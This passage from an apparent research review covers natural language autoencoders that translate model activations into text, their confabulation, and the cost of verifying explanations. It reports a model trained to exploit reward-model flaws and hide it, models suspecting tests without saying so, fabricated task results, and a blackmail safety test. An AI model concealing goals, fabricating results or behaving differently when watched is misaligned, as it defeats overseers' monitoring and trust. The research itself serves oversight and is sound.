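In a second test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give more odd numbers. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld suggest the weaker reading that the numbers added to the model's activations carry the content of the edit and act much as a new instruction would. The weaker reading is safer because the steering depends on the difference between two texts. It therefore tests whether the reconstructor can translate edited words, such as "rabbit" and "mouse", more than it tests the rest of the description.

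Anthropic also uses the method to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected one. The rate fell or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But, as Šekrst and Geld object, the same would happen if the activations merely reflected artificial formatting.

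The researchers ran a firmer test on a model with a planted secret. Earlier work had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the auditor, could find the root cause of the model's behavior using only conversation and the descriptions. Features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. Because the verbalizer began as a copy of this model, some of the information in its descriptions may have come from the verbalizer itself rather than from the activations. This matters less to an auditor looking for a secret than to someone who wants to know what information the model was using at a particular moment.

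Descriptions can also contain information that a model fails to give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. The model guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. But the descriptions may lack causal information. When Karvonen and colleagues gave such descriptions to a model predicting the effects of edits to a prompt, its predictions did not improve.

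### More useful and less supported

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false statements about the text in the verbalizer's descriptions. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage never mentioned. Specific claims, such as names and quotations, were wrong more often than claims about the general theme. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

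In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that the training made confabulation worse. One judge model answered questions using only the description, a second checked each claim against the text, and a third counted defects in the writing.

The descriptions became more useful during reinforcement learning. To test whether they captured more than the topic, the researchers paired texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked who had lent the book. Before reinforcement learning, a text's own description made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the other text's description did. After a few hundred training steps, the factor was between about three and eleven.

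Over the same period, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects rose. Lek and colleagues averaged the two into an index, whose correlation with the fraction of variance explained was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be highly correlated, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction requires more confabulation. The researchers leave that question open.

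They also checked four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. Using the systems' descriptions, a judge picked the real continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Yet the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in those descriptions.

One of their examples helps explain how both can be true. In the text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reconstructor can still use them, because they show that the text gives someone's real name, and the last one ends like "Grizzell".

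Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found direct evidence for this by deleting claims one at a time. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the text damaged it more than removing unrelated false claims. The title of the Korean source combines a country, a dynasty and official records in three words, so it can receive a higher reward than a cautious phrase would. The reward includes no penalty for the title being absent from the text.

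A statement that the text doesn't support may still describe what the activation encodes. When Opus 4.6 was about to answer an English prompt in Russian, the references to Russian were the most valuable part of the descriptions, but a judge that checked them against the prompt could have marked them as unsupported. The verbalizer might also infer a true statement about the text that the activation didn't contain. These confabulation rates are therefore a general warning about the verbalizer's reliability, and an overseer can't use them to identify which statements about the model are false.

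More training doesn't always help auditors. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 steps. After that, descriptions became less likely to mention how the model had solved a maths problem, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. They suggest that details useful for reconstruction had displaced details useful for auditing, which would be over-optimisation.

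### Looking for repeated claims

A simple remedy is to trust claims that recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims that appeared at several of these tokens were more often true. They look for repeated themes and give little weight to isolated details.

The rule has the same limit as voting among judges who share errors. Neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat the same mistake across many of them. The researchers could test the rule only on claims about the text, where they could look up the answer, so it is unknown whether repetition is equally good evidence for claims about what the model believes.

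The reconstructor can serve as a second check. If removing a claim doesn't affect the reconstruction, the claim probably doesn't describe the activation. But the difference in effect between true and false claims was clear only on average, and was too noisy to judge a single claim.

### A richer reconstruction target

Lek and colleagues changed the reward itself, because the original one gives no credit for some true information. When h and ĥ both have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve for a given description is

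2 − 2 × (length of the average of all activations that fit the description)

Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. Without a description, the four directions average to zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left still average to zero. The error therefore stays at 2, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the description, even though it is true and informative.

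The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and the reconstructor has to use the description to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy could equally have come from "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" now identifies the source as "right". Averaged over many noise levels, the reconstruction score rewards a description for narrowing down the possible activations, even when the average of those activations stays the same.

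The table compares the released systems, Lek and colleagues' own runs of the original method, and Flow-NLA. Accuracy is the share of questions about the text that a judge answered correctly from the description.

| Model described | Method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Accuracy | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 92.6% | 79.4% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original method, rerun | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
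| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 83.1% | 84.7% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Original method, rerun | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Original method, rerun | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept the accuracy and cut the unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points compared with the reruns, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't require claims to be true either. A verbalizer that wrote "right" or "left" at random for every horizontal activation would get the same reward as one that wrote "horizontal", because the reconstructor would learn to interpret both words as "horizontal".

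### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 the text up to the chosen token, four continuations of that text and a group of descriptions. The model scored each description from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims. They added this score to the reconstruction reward, weighted to account for about half of the variation in reward.

When the researchers did this for only the last 50 of 550 training steps, the share of accurate claims rose substantially. The descriptions became less sensitive to concepts they had inserted into the activations, but results on the other tests did not get meaningfully worse.

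Using the judge throughout training also reduced false claims, but mainly by making the descriptions vague. One passage announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. Without the judge, the verbalizer wrongly placed the event at other universities, including Berkeley. After training with the judge throughout, it described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", probably in a university setting, which was true but would fit many other passages.

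The judge's instructions were to give almost no credit for vague statements and to penalise errors heavily, so a verbalizer that often gets details wrong still scores better by leaving them out. The judge could not check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them. It can therefore make the checkable claims more accurate without directly rewarding the verbalizer for being right about the model, which is what the overseer wants to understand.

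### Use as a monitor

Anthropic's interest in these tools has become more urgent because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so anyone who reads only the chain of thought will miss more of what the model is doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The update also reports that Anthropic now uses tools for translating activations into text as a basis for its production monitors, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

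The published tests show why an alarm from such a monitor needs confirming. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete and kept the cases where it invented a result. They looked for descriptions suggesting that it knew the result was fake. About 1% of transcripts without a fabrication gave a false alarm. If one transcript in a thousand contained a fabrication and the monitor caught half of them, it would raise 5 correct alarms and about 100 false ones among 10,000 transcripts. The researchers also knew where the invented result was and examined the activations there, whereas a monitor would have to search the whole transcript.

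An omission from a description is also hard to interpret. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the researchers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, and this suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions of those tokens than in the model's own writing. It was missing even from the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion.

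## What verification costs

Confirming an alarm from an activation monitor takes an expert's time. For other checks, an overseer has to build the verifier, run it on each candidate explanation, and label examples to measure how often it is wrong. Someone also has to read the explanations that pass.

A check can take little compute to run but a lot of work to set up. Lean checks a proof with very little compute, but someone must first write the formal statement. Tests run in seconds, but *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on code verifiers, notes that programs with tests are scarce and that writing tests by hand at scale is impractical.

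### The cost of one good candidate

Let c_g be the cost of generating a candidate and c_v the cost of checking it. As before, p is the share of candidates that are good and t is the share of good candidates that the verifier accepts. Each attempt costs c_g + c_v and produces a good accepted candidate with probability pt, so it takes 1/(pt) attempts on average to get one:

cost per good accepted candidate = (c_g + c_v) / (pt)

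When t is 0.9, this is 5.6 times as much as one attempt takes on an easy question (p = 0.2) and 56 times as much on a hard one (p = 0.02).

The formula leaves out f, the share of bad candidates that the verifier accepts. A "verifier" that accepted everything would therefore look like a bargain, with t at 1 and no running cost. The bill arrives when someone has to sort the good candidates from the bad. If an expert reads every accepted candidate at a cost of c_h, each good one takes 1/precision readings:

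total cost = (c_g + c_v) / (pt) + c_h / precision

Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, each candidate the expert reads costs $20, and the verifier accepts 10% of bad candidates. On the hard question, one good explanation then costs $5.56 in attempts and $129 in reading. Without a verifier, the expert would have to read 50 candidates to find a good one, which would cost $1,000. So a verifier can save most of the expert's time even if most of the candidates it accepts are wrong, provided the expert reads them.

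### A cheap check before an expensive one

An overseer can save money by running a cheap check first and an expensive one only on the candidates that pass. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the two checks, t₁ and t₂ the shares of good candidates they accept, and s₁ the share of all candidates that pass the first. If their errors are independent, the cost per good accepted candidate is

(c_g + c₁ + s₁c₂) / (p × t₁ × t₂)

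Suppose generating a candidate explanation takes 1 unit of effort, the low-effort check takes 0.1, and the high-effort check takes 20. Both checks accept 90% of good candidates, and the low-effort check accepts 10% of bad ones.

| Question | Expensive check alone | Cheap check first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (p = 0.2) | 117 | 39 |
| Hard (p = 0.02) | 1,167 | 211 |

The saving is larger on the hard question because the cheap check removes more of the pool. But the check also rejects a tenth of the good candidates, and replacing them costs money. If the second check also cost only 0.1, adding the cheap first check would raise the cost on the easy question from 6.1 to 7.0.

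*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) tried this on partial solutions to maths problems. Adding gates that use little compute before the verifier cut its calls from 64 to 58 and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.6%. Adding a step that chose where to use the calls cut them further to 54 and raised accuracy to 51.8%. Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted candidate, instead of always using the full budget, took 5 to 25% less compute and succeeded about as often.

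An explanation may also have to pass several checks, for example that its premise is true and that its claimed edit changes the prediction. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) proposes an algorithm that learns which candidates take little effort to certify and divides the budget to certify as many as possible. This suits someone who needs many sound answers better than an overseer looking for hidden reasons, since a strange but true reason may take the most effort to certify.

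### More candidates or more checking

When the verifier is a language model, the compute it uses could generate more candidates instead. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses on maths problems. In majority voting, the model writes many solutions and the most common answer wins. In generative verification, it writes fewer solutions and several critiques of each, and the solution with the best average verdict wins. With S solutions and V critiques of each, the cost in units of one solution is

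S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a critique relative to a solution. For their trained verifier λ was 2, so a solution with 32 critiques costs 65 units, and checking four solutions costs as much as voting among 260.

Earlier comparisons counted only the solutions generated. By that measure, verification matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. When all the compute is counted, voting does better at low budgets. The table shows how much more compute verification needed to match voting's best result than voting used to reach it.

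| Model and problems | To match voting | To beat it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 (harder problems) | 16 times | 256 times | almost double |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions for the small Llama model. A verifier can still pick out correct answers that are too rare to win a vote, so verification outperforms voting at high compute budgets and helps most on hard problems. Singhi and colleagues found that, at those budgets, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of critiques per solution. Their fitted curves imply that a budget 100 times larger should be used for about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many critiques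 of each.

Training a verifier can reduce the compute needed to run it. A verifier trained for the task needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used verifiers that give a score without writing a critique. These can do worse on their own, but when combined with voting they beat generative verification, which does write a critique, by up to 15.3% on AIME 2025 at a fixed compute budget.

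No fixed split works everywhere. Iyengar tried several rules on other models and benchmarks, including one adapted from Singhi and colleagues' curves, and each fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best choice in hindsight in at least one case. A plan based on a small labelled pilot stayed within 0.8 points of the best choice. The adapted rule did badly on MATH because it required the strongest model, and some budgets were too small for even one solution from that model.

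Voting is also a poor substitute for checking when the candidates are explanations, since a model can keep giving the same wrong reason.

The overseer also has to divide attempts among questions. If each attempt at a question has probability p of producing a good candidate, the chance that the first N attempts fail and the next one succeeds is p(1 − p)^N, which is highest when p is 1/(N + 1). For the eleventh attempt, this chance is 3.5% when p is 0.09, 1.6% when p is 0.02 and 0.05% when p is 0.5. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) criticises the common rule of giving harder questions more attempts. The rule is nearly optimal when the model solves most of the questions, but it achieves almost none of the possible gain when the model fails most of them, because hopeless questions use up the budget. Doing better requires estimating each question's difficulty, and the gain shrinks as the estimates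 get less accurate.

### Problems without a cheap check

Some questions have no easy check. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two earlier benchmarks of open mathematical problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, which include only problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial. A program can easily test such an object, although finding one is hard. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test.

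Even for suitable problems, verifiers take a lot of work to write and can be faulty. In July 2026, FrontierMath: Open Problems withdrew two problems because their verifiers would not reliably recognise a correct solution. A verifier can also confirm only that a proposed object works, not that no such object exists. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10 to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind.

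FrontierMath Erdős avoids these limits by using Lean, which can check a proof of a general statement or of its negation. But the conjectures must first be formalised. Contributors to a public library had already formalised 50 of the 68, and Bloom had to review machine-written formalisations of the other 18. A model may also have to rebuild standard results that Lean's library lacks, so it can run out of money even when it has found the right argument.

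At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, each solved problem costs about $10,000, nearly all of it for the search rather than the check. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra brought the number of solved problems to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or $44,000 each. The model solved one problem on all six attempts, once for only $47, but solved none of 56 others in 172 completed attempts.

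Having experts read proofs avoids the work of formalising them, but the reading has to be repeated for every new AI system tested. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions. They could judge novelty and exposition as well as correctness. Using Lean does not remove the need for experts. Mathematicians know that the five new proofs are correct but still have to work out what ideas they contain.

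Explanations of a model's behaviour can also make general claims, such as "The prediction never depends on sex". One re-run can refute such a claim, but confirming it requires trying every input, as does confirming that an edit is minimal.

### When people do the checking

People also weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

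People who saw the path accepted wrong suggestions less often than those who didn't on large mazes, but about as often on small and medium ones. On a large maze, following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. Further experiments fit this account, since people caught more errors when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer paid more.

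Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify the answer. They list 29 results from earlier experiments and check whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. In the other 24, the pair either did no better or did equally well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published.

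They also argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, because even an unfaithful explanation is enough if it lets the reader confirm the answer. They exclude audits of the model from this claim.

Tests with newer models give weak evidence that explanations help people check answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and maths questions that most participants could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The last column below is calculated from the reported accuracy figures.

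| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people had the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, with two-sided arguments as with the full trace. The figures therefore don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With 25 people per group, the smaller differences could be chance. In every condition, people accepted right answers less than 1.5 times as often as wrong ones, so their approval was little evidence that an answer was right.

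Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested 19 students who could mostly check the maths themselves. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found that when models did the judging, justifications from more accurate models tended to make errors harder to detect. Adding outside information, such as conflicts with the model's other solutions or the results of a fact-check, helped, but rewording the justifications or adding statements of confidence did not.

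In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers faster, and no less accurately overall, when they had either relevant passages from the source or a model's explanation. But the explanation also recommended a verdict, and people who relied on it missed errors. Offering evidence may not be enough either, since *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people in earlier studies actively inspected the sources behind an AI's answer.

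Another way to save attention is to show people less. OpenAI's automatic code reviewer comments on possible bugs, and each comment takes a programmer's time to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10, an AI code reviewer should show a comment only when its chance of being right is above 21%. The reviewer's developers deliberately let it miss some bugs to keep false alarms rare, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many. They also warn that teams could start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee.

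### Dividing a fixed number of expert hours

Suppose a verifier has accepted 1,000 explanations and an expert has 25 hours, enough to read 100 of them properly. Using a good explanation gains 1 point and using a bad one loses 4, so, as before, an explanation is worth using only if it is more than 80% likely to be good. The overseer thinks the verifier's precision is either 90% or 60%, and considers the two equally likely.

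The expert could pick 100 explanations, read them and use the good ones, on average 75. The other 900 would go unused, because with an average precision of 75% they would do more harm than good. Or the expert could audit the verifier by reading a random 100 and use the result to decide what to do with the other 900.

| Verifier's precision | Score from the 100 read | Score from the 900 unread | Total |
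|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 450 | 540 |
| 60% | 60 | 0 (discarded) | 60 |

The audit scores 300 on average, four times as much as reading alone, and it doesn't need all 100 readings. If the expert reads 30 randomly chosen explanations and fails the verifier when more than seven are bad, the verdict is wrong less than 5% of the time in either case. The expert can use the other 70 readings for the explanations where a mistake would do the most damage.

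Auditing scores higher here because one result applies to 900 other explanations. With only 120 accepted explanations, the audit would score 80 on average and reading alone 75. An audit also gains little when the precision is close to the threshold. Distinguishing 82% from 78% with similar confidence would take about 1,600 readings, and using an unread explanation would gain or lose only a tenth of a point on average. In that case, the expert should read the explanations that matter most.

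Reading accepted explanations says nothing about the good ones that the verifier rejected, and these affect the budget, since halving t doubles the cost of each good candidate. An audit should therefore include some rejected candidates. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show how to combine a cheap rater with an expert to estimate average quality. The cheap rater scores everything, the expert scores a random fraction, and the differences between them correct the cheap rater's bias. The best fraction to send to the expert is

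√( (cheap cost / expert cost) × D / (V − D) )

where D is the average squared difference between the two ratings and V is the variance of the expert's ratings. For yes-or-no verdicts, D is the share of candidates on which they disagree and V is p(1 − p).

Suppose the verifier that judges 90% of candidates correctly costs a hundredth as much as the expert. On the easy question, D is 0.1 and V is 0.16, so the expert should read 13% of the candidates. The variance of the estimate is then 27% lower than if the same money were spent on the expert alone. On the hard question, V is only about 0.02, which is less than D, so the method sends every candidate to the expert and doesn't use the verifier. The verifier still agrees with the expert on 90% of candidates, but rejecting every candidate would match the expert on 98%.
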